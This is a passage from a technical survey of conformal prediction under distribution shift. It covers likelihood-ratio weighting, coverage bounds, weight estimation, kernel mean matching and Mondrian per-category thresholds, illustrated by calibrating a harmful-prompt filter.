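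The researchers created the shift themselves, so they knew the likelihood ratio exactly and could keep the relation between input and answer the same. The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives no evidence that they hold for a real shift. It also used five numerical variables, which are much easier to handle than text.

In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) apply the weights to related methods that output a probability distribution for the answer instead of a set. They conjecture that the resulting method is valid and support the conjecture with simulations.

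### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the likelihood ratio depends only on the answer y. It is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where q(y) is the frequency of y in deployment and p(y) is its frequency in calibration. This creates a new difficulty because the new example's weight depends on the answer being predicted.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, solve this by testing each candidate answer with its own weight. To test y, they give the new example the weight w(y), place its share of the total weight at +∞ and compute a threshold. They include y in the set if its score is at or below that threshold. The weight is correct when the candidate is the true answer, so weighted exchangeability again guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α when the ratios are known.

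Their simulation had three classes with frequencies of 10, 60 and 30 per cent in calibration and 30, 20 and 50 per cent in deployment, which gives weights of 3, 1/3 and 5/3. Over 1,000 repetitions, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the nominal level, while that of the weighted version reached it. The results were the same on a dataset of wine quality ratings, which they resampled so that one class fell from 50 to 10 per cent and another rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

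Small samples cause the same problem as before, but now only for particular answers. With 20 calibration examples in the proportions of the simulation, the calibration weights add up to 20. A candidate from the first class would have 3/23 of the total weight, or 13 per cent. This exceeds α = 0.1, so every prediction set would include that class. A candidate from the second class would have only 1.6 per cent, so its threshold would be finite.

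Label weights require only one number for each possible answer, while covariate weights require a function of the whole input. But the two rely on different assumptions, and a developer has to decide which is closer to the truth. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a disease that causes symptoms. During a pandemic, more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same, so label shift is a reasonable assumption.

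### What one calibration draw guarantees

All these guarantees are marginal, meaning they average over calibration draws, but a deployed filter depends on a single draw. With a large calibration set and continuous scores, the weighted threshold gives coverage below the nominal level for about half of draws. The same is true without shift, but weighting makes the shortfalls larger. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) illustrates this on four public regression datasets, where the weighted method's coverage had heavier tails across draws.

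Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the size of this variation. He studies a slightly simpler threshold that leaves out the new input's share and is therefore the same for every input. Because the original threshold is never lower, his limits on under-coverage apply to it too. With a large calibration set of m examples, the variance of training-conditional coverage is approximately

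[α²K² + (1 − 2α)T] / m.

Here K² is the average weight of a deployment input, and T is the same average with covered inputs counted as zero. In the running example, K² is 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.56. T includes only the weights of prompts that the filter blocks, which are 2 per cent of ordinary prompts and 13.4 per cent of alarming-looking ones, so it is 0.33. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.95 without weighting.

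Based on the effective sample size of 390, we would have expected 1.5 points. This rule of thumb is accurate when weights and scores are unrelated, but it is slightly optimistic here because most blocked prompts have a large weight.

A developer who wants a guarantee for the threshold actually in use needs a bound that holds for most calibration draws. The 2024 bound assumes that no weight exceeds some number B. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws, the error rate is at most

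α + (√(2B ln(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/m).

The bound shows how the error shrinks with more data, but nobody can use it to certify a threshold because the constant C is unknown. Even with C set to zero, the bound would be too loose for the running example. With B = 3.5, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it would allow the error rate to exceed its target by 33 percentage points.

The 2024 proof controls the weighted distribution of scores at all thresholds at once. Pournaderi's later paper shows that this is unnecessary. If coverage falls short by γ, the threshold must lie below one fixed point of the deployment score distribution. This can happen only if a certain average over the calibration set differs from its expected value by at least γ, and a standard inequality bounds the probability of such a difference. In the simplest resulting bound, the shortfall exceeds γ with probability at most exp(−2mγ²/B²).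 In the running example, with the same δ, this bound allows a shortfall of 13.5 points, and a refinement that takes the variance into account allows about 6.

The developer can then set a higher nominal level to offset the possible shortfall. In the running example, the paper's formula shows that a nominal level of about 94.5 per cent ensures at least 90 per cent coverage for at least 95 per cent of calibration draws. The formula is cautious, since a normal approximation suggests about 93 per cent would be enough.

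### A rare group with a large weight

The largest weight can make a shift look far worse than it is. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration source and about 1 per cent of deployment, with no other change. The weight is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside. A bound based on B = 21 treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, although 99 per cent of deployment inputs are hardly affected.

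At α = 0.05, the prediction sets fail to cover 5 per cent of deployment inputs. Even if these included the whole subgroup, it would make up only about a fifth of them. The relevant weight is therefore the average over the 5 per cent of deployment inputs with the largest weights, which is 5.2. Using 5.2 instead of 21 makes the effective calibration set about four times as large. This refinement does not help in the running example, because the large weight applies to 70 per cent of deployment prompts, so the average over the top 10 per cent is still 3.5.

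Pournaderi proves that some loss is unavoidable. For any rule that uses a single threshold, there are score distributions on which its coverage misses the nominal level by order √(K²α(1 − α)/m) with substantial probability. In the subgroup example K² is only 1.2, so the unavoidable loss is small.

### Rejection sampling as an alternative

Park and colleagues had earlier proposed an alternative to weighting, which keeps each calibration example with probability w(Xᵢ)/B and discards the rest. In the running example, this keeps all 200 alarming-looking prompts and about 86 of the 800 ordinary ones, which matches the deployment mix of 70 to 30. The remaining examples are a sample from the deployment distribution, so exact binomial bounds apply to them. The disadvantage is that only about m/B examples remain, which is 5 per cent of the calibration set in the subgroup example.

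Pournaderi compared the two methods on simulated regression data with this subgroup. Both had to reach 95 per cent coverage for at least 95 per cent of calibration draws. The table gives the median increase in interval width over a weighted threshold with no safety margin. The clipped versions cap the weights and make the target stricter to allow for the resulting bias.

| Calibration examples | Weighted | Rejection sampling | Weighted, clipped | Rejection sampling, clipped |
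|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 18.4% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |

Without clipping, the weighted method gave narrower intervals at every size. Clipping removed most of the difference at 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Standard errors could reach seven points at 2,000 examples and two points at the larger sizes, so the small differences between the clipped versions mean little.

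The order reversed when large weights were common. In a simulation where the weights changed smoothly across all inputs, rejection sampling widened the intervals by 5 to 12 per cent, and the weighted method widened them by 7 to 16 per cent. Clipped rejection sampling also gave the narrowest intervals on four real datasets with strong artificial shifts. The running example is closer to these cases than to the rare-subgroup case, because its large weight applies to most deployment prompts.

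A third option is to ignore the weights and calibrate at a stricter level. If the total variation distance between calibration and deployment is smaller than α, it is enough to calibrate at α minus that distance. In the subgroup example the distance is about 0.01, so the developer would calibrate for a 4 per cent error rate instead of 5 per cent. With up to 5,000 examples, this was about as good as clipped rejection sampling. It cannot work in the running example because the distance there is 0.5.

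Rejection sampling also adds randomness. Pournaderi fixed one calibration set of 5,000 examples from the subgroup example and repeated the random selection 300 times. Coverage ranged from 93.3 to 98.8 per cent. Two developers using rejection sampling on the same data could therefore deploy noticeably different thresholds, whereas the weighted method would always give them the same one.

However, rejection sampling requires only the weights and their maximum, while the sharper weighted guarantee also requires K² and the average of the largest weights. When Pournaderi estimated these two quantities from 10,000 unlabelled examples, the weighted intervals with 5,000 calibration examples were 29 per cent wider than the baseline, compared with 19 per cent for rejection sampling. With a million unlabelled examples, the figures were 13 and 18 per cent. Both methods used the exact likelihood ratio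 in all these comparisons.

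## Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

In the running example, the developer knew that alarming-looking prompts rise from 20 to 70 per cent of harmless traffic, so they could compute the weights with two divisions. A real developer is more likely to have a log of deployment prompts that nobody has labelled. This can be enough, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the labels. But the weights are then only estimates, and bad estimates can leave coverage about as far from its target as using no weights.

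### Weights from a classifier

A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a second model to guess which collection an input came from.

1. Pool n inputs from the calibration source with m inputs from deployment, and label each one by its origin.
2. Train a classifier that outputs c(x), its estimated probability that x came from deployment.
3. Convert this probability to odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
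4. Multiply the odds by n/m. The result is the estimated weight ŵ(x).

Step 4 corrects for the sizes of the two samples. If x has probability p(x) in calibration and q(x) in deployment, the pool contains about n·p(x) copies of x from calibration and m·q(x) from deployment. A perfect classifier therefore gives odds of m·q(x)/(n·p(x)) that x came from deployment. Multiplying these odds by n/m leaves the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x).

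Suppose the developer pools 1,000 harmless calibration prompts with 4,000 harmless deployment prompts. Of the ordinary prompts, 800 come from calibration and 1,200 from deployment, so the odds that an ordinary prompt came from deployment are 1.5. For alarming-looking prompts, the counts are 200 and 2,800, so the odds are 14. Dividing the odds by four, because the deployment sample is four times as large, gives the correct weights of 0.375 and 3.5. Skipping this division would not change the threshold, because a constant factor cancels, but a cap on the weights only makes sense if they are on the right scale.

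A filter's calibration set contains only harmless prompts, while a deployment log contains harmful ones too. A classifier that compares the two directly therefore gives too much weight to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, a kind of prompt that is harmful half the time gets twice the weight it should have relative to a kind that is always harmless. The developer can avoid this by comparing the log with all the traffic that the harmless calibration prompts came from.

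Tibshirani and colleagues tried the classifier method on their airfoil data, where the true weights had given 90.8 per cent coverage. Weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0 per cent. Logistic regression had an advantage because it assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of the inputs, which was true for these data. The more flexible random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2 per cent of cases they also gave a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite weight, so the researchers limited the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

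Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that odds are very sensitive to small errors when the probability is near 1. If the true probability is 0.99, the odds are 99, but if the classifier estimates 0.9999, the estimated odds are 9,999. This error of less than one percentage point makes the weight about a hundred times too large, so a highly accurate classifier can still give useless weights.

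### How far weight errors can lower coverage

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, needed estimated weights for a medical question. They wanted to predict how a patient would respond to a treatment, using data from people who had received it and who might differ from the patient population. They bounded the loss of coverage from wrong weights:

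coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

The expectation is taken over inputs from the calibration source, and the estimated weights must be scaled to average 1 over those inputs. The bound assumes independent calibration examples and pure covariate shift. It also requires the developer to fit the weight function on data separate from the calibration set.

The bound follows from the guarantee for known weights. Once scaled to average 1, the estimated weights are the exact likelihood ratio for some other deployment distribution, so the weighted method has coverage of at least 1 − α on that distribution. The total variation distance between that distribution and the real one is half the expected absolute error in the weights, and the coverage of the same prediction sets on the two distributions differs by at most this distance.

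Suppose the developer estimates that 60 per cent of harmless deployment prompts look alarming, when 70 per cent do. The estimated weights are 0.5 for ordinary prompts and 3 for alarming-looking ones, instead of 0.375 and 3.5. The expected absolute error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the bound guarantees at least 80 per cent coverage. The real loss of coverage would be much smaller if the resulting threshold passed 97.5 per cent of ordinary prompts and 85 per cent of alarming-looking ones. Coverage would then be 90 per cent on the estimated mix and 88.75 per cent on the real one.

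Pournaderi proves a similar bound for a single calibration draw and shows that only weight errors related to the score matter. For example, weights that wrongly favour prompts ending with a full stop do not affect coverage if the harm scores do not depend on punctuation. In his experiments, the actual effect on coverage could be ten times smaller than the total variation distance. A developer cannot compute either quantity because both depend on the true weights. They also cannot tell from the calibration data whether the estimated weights correspond to the right deployment distribution, because the calibration data would be the same whatever that distribution was.

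A developer who can bound each weight from above and below can keep an exact guarantee. Pournaderi assigns the lower bound to scores below a candidate threshold and the upper bound to scores above it, which can only raise the final threshold. If the developer knows that between 65 and 75 per cent of harmless deployment prompts look alarming, the method raises coverage on the true mix from 90 to roughly 91.5 per cent. The filter then blocks slightly fewer harmful prompts.

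The requirement to fit the classifier on separate data is easy to break. A flexible classifier trained on the calibration prompts can memorise them and then give them lower weights than similar prompts it has never seen. In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues fitted their classifiers on the calibration inputs, so Lei and Candès's bound does not explain the good result.

### Kernel mean matching

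Kernel mean matching finds the weights without training a classifier. It chooses them so that the weighted calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs on average, as measured by a kernel, a function k(x, z) that is larger when x and z are more similar. A common kernel equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

1. Represent every input by a vector of features, chosen so that the product of two inputs' vectors equals their kernel value.
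2. Average the feature vectors of the deployment inputs.
3. Give each calibration input a weight and take the weighted average of their feature vectors.
4. Choose the weights that minimise the squared distance between the two averages. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the weights must average approximately 1.
5. Divide the weights by their total and compute the weighted threshold from the calibration scores.

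The feature vectors may have infinitely many entries, but we don't need to compute them, because the squared distance in step 4, when multiplied out, involves them only through kernel values between pairs of inputs. A calibration input gets a large weight if many deployment inputs resemble it, and calibration inputs that resemble one another share the weight between them.

We can check this on the running example. Let the kernel be 1 for two prompts of the same kind and 0 otherwise, so that the average feature vector is the share of each kind. To match the deployment shares, 0.8 times the weight on ordinary prompts must equal 0.3, and 0.2 times the weight on alarming-looking prompts must equal 0.7. The weights are again 0.375 and 3.5.

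Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the resulting coverage error by the sum of two main parts. The first is proportional to the distance that remains after matching, known as the maximum mean discrepancy. It also contains a constant that a developer doesn't know, which depends on how smoothly the score distribution changes between similar inputs. For 95 per cent of draws of the calibration answers, the second part is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. In the running example, where the effective sample size is 390, the second part is about 31 percentage points even if the match is perfect. Reducing it to five points would take an effective sample size of about 15,500.

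This bound can't certify a threshold, but it suggests a way to compare sets of weights, because both the remaining distance and the effective sample size can be calculated without labels. In the paper's experiments, methods with a smaller sum of the remaining distance and one over the square root of the effective sample size generally had coverage closer to the nominal level.

### Why prompts are difficult

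A likelihood ratio reflects every difference between two collections, including differences that have nothing to do with harm. One collection of prompts might contain one-line questions and the other paragraph-long tasks with formatting instructions. Prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, keep much of this stylistic information, so a classifier trained on them may separate the two collections almost perfectly.

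Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of calibration and deployment prompts. The classifier assigns 990 of 1,000 held-out calibration prompts a 0.1 per cent probability of coming from deployment, and the other 10 a probability of 50 per cent. Their weights are about 0.001 and 1, and the effective sample size is about 12. A typical deployment prompt, with a probability of 99.9 per cent, has a weight of 999, while the calibration weights sum to about 11, so the threshold for that prompt is infinite.

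The average weight in this example is 0.011, but a correct likelihood ratio averages 1 over the calibration source. This suggests that most deployment prompts have almost no similar prompts in the calibration data, or that the classifier's probabilities are wrong. If there are no similar calibration prompts at all, the ratio is undefined and a better classifier cannot help. Lei and Candès give such an input infinite weight, which makes its prediction interval the whole number line. But the usual version of kernel mean matching leaves the new input's own weight out of the threshold calculation, so a prompt unlike anything in the calibration set gets the same finite threshold as every other prompt.

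### Clipping, fewer dimensions and refusal

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. This keeps a few examples from dominating the threshold, but the weights then represent a milder shift than the real one. Pournaderi allows for this by subtracting the total variation distance between the two shifts from the tolerated error rate α.

Capping the weights means calibrating for a lower error rate, and the reduction is larger when more deployment inputs have large weights. In his subgroup example, where few do, a cap of 1 lowers the tolerated error rate only from 5 to 4 per cent. In the running example, where most do, a cap of 3 is equivalent to assuming that 66.7 per cent of harmless prompts look alarming instead of 70, so the developer has to calibrate for an error rate of 6.7 per cent instead of 10. The effective sample size rises only from 390 to about 424. With a cap of 2,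 the assumed share falls to 57 per cent, and the difference of almost 13 points exceeds the whole tolerated error.

When the true weights are unknown, the coverage lost by clipping them is also unknown. Pournaderi describes a method by Wang and Goel that learns the clipped ratio directly and estimates this loss from unlabelled calibration inputs. Because the true ratio averages 1, the loss is at most the amount by which the clipped average falls below 1. With a cap of 3 in the running example, the clipped average is 0.9, so the bound is 10 percentage points. This is valid but loose, since the actual loss is 3.3 points.

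Another option is to estimate the ratio from a few features instead of the whole input. In the hospital example, a single patient attribute was enough. For prompts, the features might be the topic and whether the wording looks alarming.

Weighting by group does not correct for shifts within a group. The weighted threshold in the running example passes 86.6 per cent of alarming-looking calibration prompts. If only 80 per cent of system administrators' alarming-looking prompts passed, coverage would be 85.4 per cent, even with the correct share of each kind of prompt.

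The third option is to give no guarantee for inputs that have no close match in the calibration set. A developer could send these prompts to a human reviewer or a slower model. This avoids extreme weights without assuming that the shift is mild, but the guarantee may then exclude the unusual prompts that made the developer worry about shift.

### KMM-CP and its results on molecules

Laghuvarapu and colleagues added this kind of refusal to kernel mean matching. Their version gives each deployment input a selection weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the calibration and selection weights together so that the weighted averages of the calibration and deployment data match, while keeping the average selection weight at or above 0.5. Inputs that the calibration data cannot match tend to get selection weights near 0. The method then drops every input with a selection weight below 0.2, repeats ordinary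 kernel mean matching on the rest and makes predictions only for those.

They tested it on five datasets, each with 2,033 to 41,132 small molecules and a yes-or-no property to predict. AMES records whether a molecule causes mutations, BBB-Martins whether it crosses the blood–brain barrier, hERG whether it is toxic to the heart, HIV whether it inhibits the virus, and Tox21 whether it is toxic in laboratory tests. The test set was the 15 per cent of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset, measured by structural fingerprint. They estimated the weights from the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer of the neural network that made the predictions, and averaged the results over five training runs.

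The table shows coverage at a nominal level of 90 per cent. The kernel density method estimates the calibration and deployment densities separately, from either all 64 numbers or an eight-number summary, and takes their ratio. The classifier is a logistic regression.

| Dataset | No weights | Kernel density, 64 numbers | Kernel density, 8 numbers | Classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective matching | Share kept |
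|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 69.8% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| BBB-Martins | 43.9% | 53.2% | 62.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG | 91.2% | 75.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
| HIV | 68.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |
| Tox21 | 58.6% | 56.4% | 84.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |

Selective matching came within about two points of the nominal level on four of the five datasets. On BBB-Martins it fell more than 21 points short, even after dropping 40 per cent of the test molecules. That dataset had only 305 calibration molecules, and its results varied by about nine points between runs.

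The classifier did well at this level on AMES and hERG, but on HIV its coverage was 99.7 per cent at every nominal level from 50 to 95 per cent. Pournaderi found the opposite ranking of classifier and kernel methods in simulations with five input variables. Logistic regression worked because the simulated shift had the form it assumes, while a kernel estimate of the ratio failed, mainly because its weights were too large. An estimator that works on one kind of shift may therefore fail on another.

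Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that selective matching reduced the average deviation of coverage from the nominal level to 6.3 points, 55 per cent less than the 14.0 points with the eight-number kernel density method. The average is over all five datasets and nominal levels from 50 to 90 per cent, and counts coverage that is too high as well as too low. The deviation was 24.4 points without weights, 24.2 with the 64-number density method, 17.8 with the classifier and 11.3 with ordinary kernel mean matching. The density method therefore worked much better with fewer dimensions.

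Without selection, kernel mean matching improved on the eight-number method by only about 19 per cent. Most of the reported gain came from the selection step, and the comparison favours that step because the other methods had to cover every test molecule. A fairer test would measure all the methods on the molecules that selection kept. The results also omit set sizes, so some of the better coverage may have come from sets that contained both answers.

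The researchers constructed the shift so that every test molecule lies farther from the centre than every calibration molecule. The exact likelihood ratio between their fingerprints therefore does not exist, which also limits what weights could achieve. Matching can still work if molecules that the network represents similarly also have similar score distributions, but this is an additional assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

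Prompts from a new source would pose the same problem. For a filter, the closest equivalent of this set-up would be to match prompts on the last hidden layer of the harm classifier. That layer may discard differences in style that a general-purpose embedding keeps. KMM-CP has no results on text, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues say that it still needs validation on other kinds of data.

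## Mondrian conformal prediction, with a separate threshold for each category

In the running example, the developer needs weights only because a single threshold passes 95 per cent of ordinary prompts but 70 per cent of alarming-looking ones. Mondrian conformal prediction gives each category its own threshold, which brings both pass rates to at least 90 per cent. It needs no weights or deployment data, but it does need enough calibration examples in every category. The method is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles.

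### The procedure and its guarantee

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10 per cent of men and for no women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, its overall error rate is 5 per cent, which matches neither group's rate. To control the error in each group, he starts with a taxonomy, a rule that assigns each input-answer pair to exactly one category.

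1. Fix the taxonomy before looking at the calibration data. It may depend on the data used to train the model.
2. Sort the calibration examples into their categories. Let n(c) be the number in category c.
3. In each category, take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q(c), where k = ⌈(n(c)+1)(1−α)⌉. If k exceeds n(c), the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new input x, find the category of each candidate answer y. Keep y if its score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold for that category.

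With a single category, Mondrian conformal prediction is ordinary split conformal prediction. A developer can also choose a different α for each category. Vovk gives the example of spam detection, where treating a legitimate email as spam usually does more harm than letting spam through.

If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α in every category. The proof applies the earlier ranking argument within one category, again assuming that no scores tie.

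1. Suppose we know the category of all n+1 examples, and the new one belongs to category c.
2. Swapping the new example with a calibration example from the same category leaves the pattern of categories unchanged. By exchangeability, both arrangements are equally likely.
3. The new score is therefore equally likely to hold each rank among the n(c)+1 scores in its category. It ranks k-th or lower with probability k/(n(c)+1), which is at least 1 − α.
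4. This is true for every pattern of categories in which the new example belongs to c, so it is also true on average.

The second step fails if the taxonomy depends on the calibration scores. Suppose a developer finds the 100 highest-scoring prompts in a calibration set of 1,000 and writes a rule that puts exactly those prompts in a category called "unusual". New prompts almost never match the rule, so nearly all of them get the threshold computed from the other 900. That threshold is the 811th smallest of the original 1,000 scores, so coverage is about 81 per cent instead of 90.

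### Categories of inputs and categories of answers

If the categories depend only on the input, such as its topic or language, the system can identify the category at test time and apply that category's threshold to every candidate answer. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, does this for models that combine several input streams, such as a camera and a laser scanner, when some of them may fail. Each combination of working streams is a category. In experiments on one synthetic problem and three real benchmarks, the method reached the target coverage for every combination. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of streams, and four streams give 15.

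If the categories are the answers themselves, the new example's category is unknown. The system therefore tests each candidate answer against the threshold calibrated on examples with that answer. The wrong candidates do not affect the guarantee, which only requires that the true answer be tested against its own threshold.

The filter described earlier sets its threshold using only harmless prompts. Calibrating a second threshold on harmful prompts would make it a Mondrian predictor. Suppose the label "harmless" is plausible for harm scores up to 0.6 and "harmful" for scores of 0.45 or more. The filter would then pass a prompt that scores 0.3, block one that scores 0.8, and send one that scores 0.5 to a human reviewer because both labels are plausible. At α = 0.1, it would automatically block at most 10 per cent of harmless prompts and automatically pass at most 10 per cent of harmful ones.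 The limit on harmful prompts holds only while new attacks resemble those in the calibration set.

Categories cannot usefully be made so small that each input has its own guarantee. Vovk proves that if no exact input has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements, any method with such a guarantee must, for almost every input, include each possible answer, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. With four possible answers and α = 0.1, the average prediction set would contain at least 3.6 of them.

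### Which shifts the guarantee survives

Let π(c) be the share of category c in deployment and C(c) the coverage within that category. Total coverage is the sum of π(c)·C(c) over all categories. If the examples within each category have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration, every C(c) is at least 1 − α. The shares add up to one, so total coverage is also at least 1 − α, whatever the shares are.

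**Mondrian calibration therefore stays valid under any change in the mix of categories, even a daily one, and the developer doesn't need to know or estimate the new mix.** If the categories are topics, it works under every covariate shift that changes only how common each topic is. If they are answers, it works under every label shift, whereas the weights of Podkopaev and Ramdas require the frequency of each answer in deployment.

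The table compares the three approaches in the running example. The thresholds come from a large calibration set, and the last column describes a user whose harmless prompts all look alarming.

| Thresholds | Ordinary prompts that pass | Alarming-looking prompts that pass | Coverage, 20% alarming | Coverage, 70% alarming | Coverage, 100% alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, unweighted | 95% | 70% | 90% | 77.5% | 70% |
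| One, weighted for 70% alarming | 98% | 86.6% | 95.7% | 90% | 86.6% |
| One per category | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guaranteeing coverage for every mix of prompt categories does not necessarily make coverage more variable than guaranteeing it for a single mix. With 800 ordinary and 200 alarming-looking calibration prompts, total coverage in deployment has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points with the two Mondrian thresholds, compared with 1.7 with the weighted threshold.

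However, the filter now blocks 10 per cent of ordinary prompts instead of 5, so a user who never asks about killing a process sees twice as many wrongful refusals. Choosing a different error rate for each category can avoid this. With α = 0.05 for ordinary prompts and 0.2 for alarming-looking ones, coverage stays between 80 and 95 per cent for every mix and is 84.5 per cent on the deployment mix.

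The looser threshold for alarming-looking prompts also lets more harmful prompts through. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the filter no longer blocks harmful prompts in this category that score between those values. Most harmful prompts probably look alarming and so fall in this category. Attackers who learn how the filter sorts prompts can also word their requests to get the looser threshold. The guarantee covers only harmless prompts, so it doesn't limit either problem.

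### Changes inside a category

Like weighting by group, Mondrian calibration does not correct for a change within a category, which can happen when the subject area changes. If the system administrators' alarming-looking prompts make up 70 per cent of the traffic and only 60 per cent of them pass, instead of 90 per cent, total coverage is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69 per cent. The whole 21-point gap comes from that category.

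Finer categories sometimes help. Suppose a fifth of the alarming-looking calibration prompts are about computing, and 60 per cent of these pass, compared with 97.5 per cent of the rest, so 90 per cent of the whole category passes. If the administrators' alarming-looking prompts are all about computing, only 60 per cent of them pass. Giving computing its own threshold turns this change within a category into a change in the mix of categories, and coverage returns to 90 per cent. However, the developer has to think of this division before calibrating, and would have only 40 of the 200 alarming-looking prompts for setting the new threshold.

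Categories also cannot overlap, so a developer who wants coverage by both topic and language needs a category for every combination, unless they use a method designed for overlapping groups. Ten topics and five languages would require 50 categories.

### How many examples a category needs

Each category now needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples for a finite threshold, which is nine at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01. With fewer, a filter passes everything in the category, and a classifier includes the corresponding answer in every prediction set. At α = 0.1, the 50 combinations of topic and language would therefore need at least 450 prompts, even if spread evenly.

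With only the minimum number of calibration examples in a category, the guarantee holds on average but the threshold is unreliable. For independent examples without ties, coverage within a category follows the same Beta distribution as before, with n(c) in place of n. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, note that with 10 examples and a nominal level of 90 per cent, about one calibration draw in nine gives coverage below 80 per cent. With 50 examples, the standard deviation of coverage is still about four percentage points, and reducing it to two takes about 220 examples.

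The more categories there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have low coverage by chance. A category with 50 examples has a 1.8 per cent chance of coverage below 80 per cent, but with 20 such categories there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one falls below that level. If deployment prompts are concentrated in that category, total coverage falls too.

A developer can allow for this by calibrating more strictly, as with a single threshold. For the 200 alarming-looking prompts in the running example, setting the threshold at the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st gives at least 90 per cent coverage for more than 95 per cent of calibration draws. This raises the average pass rate in the category to 93.5 per cent, so more harmful prompts also get through.

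### A large gain for rare classes

Separate thresholds are most useful when one class is rare and difficult to recognise. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested them on 15 public two-class datasets, including credit card fraud, cancer screening and truck failures. The rarer class made up between 0.17 and 30 per cent of each dataset. They used seven types of classifier, three ways of adjusting the classifiers' probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs across the datasets. The nominal coverage was 90 per cent.

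| Method | Coverage of the rarer class | Average set size | Sets without exactly one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| One threshold per class | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |

In the truck data, failures make up only 1.7 per cent of the examples, so a predictor with a single threshold could miss all of them and still have 98.3 per cent coverage. With classifiers based on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, a single threshold covered 0.8 per cent of failures and separate thresholds covered 89.8 per cent. Two more elaborate scores, designed to adapt the size of the sets to the difficulty of the input, raised the single threshold's average coverage of the rarer class across all the datasets to only 55.6 and 48.7 per cent.

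However, the separate thresholds made predictions less decisive. The set sizes imply that about 37 per cent of the sets contained both answers, compared with about 8 per cent for a single threshold. Someone has to review these cases, or the system has to decide them in some other way.

Singh and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their experiment tests the effect of rare classes rather than a shift. But their results imply that if failures rose to half of the truck cases and nothing else changed, total coverage would fall from 90 to about 46 per cent with one threshold and stay close to 90 per cent with separate thresholds.

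### A doubtful case with small groups

Rafe and Das (2026) got much less encouraging results with separate thresholds in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They used a survey of 4,591 American adults to predict how positive or negative each person expected AI's effect to be, on a five-point scale. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education and calibrated at a nominal level of 90 per cent. The average number of calibration respondents per group ranged from 32 to 355.

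For each of 100 random splits, they measured the spread, the difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. They weighted respondents to represent the adult population. With their strongest model, XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, the spread averaged 13.5 points with one threshold and 14.7 points with 12 separate thresholds. Prediction sets grew slightly, from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. Separate thresholds also increased the spread for two other models, but reduced it from 13.8 to 10.9 points for a baseline that ignored all information about the respondent.

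Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds are not a dependable way to make coverage fairer, but their group averages for XGBoost support a milder conclusion. Averaged over the 100 splits, coverage ranged across the groups from 86.7 to 92.3 per cent with one threshold and from 89.7 to 93.5 per cent with separate ones, so the spread narrowed from 5.6 to 3.8 points. The guarantee applies only to the average over calibration draws, and on that average separate thresholds brought every group close to 90 per cent or above, although they did not make coverage more even within a typical split.

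Part of the 13.5 points is also measurement noise. The smallest group had only about 32 test respondents, so its measured coverage has a standard deviation of roughly five points. Measured coverage would vary across the 12 groups even if the true coverage of each were exactly 90 per cent.

The two studies are compatible when we compare the error that separate thresholds remove with the noise they add. In the 15 datasets, one threshold left coverage of the rarer class almost 60 points below target on average, far more than the noise in a small category. In the survey, the worst-covered group was only 3.3 points below target, and with 45 calibration respondents, its coverage under its own threshold had a standard deviation of about four points. In the running example, one threshold leaves coverage of alarming-looking prompts 20 points below target, and 200 calibration prompts give a standard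 deviation of about two points, so separate thresholds are clearly worthwhile.

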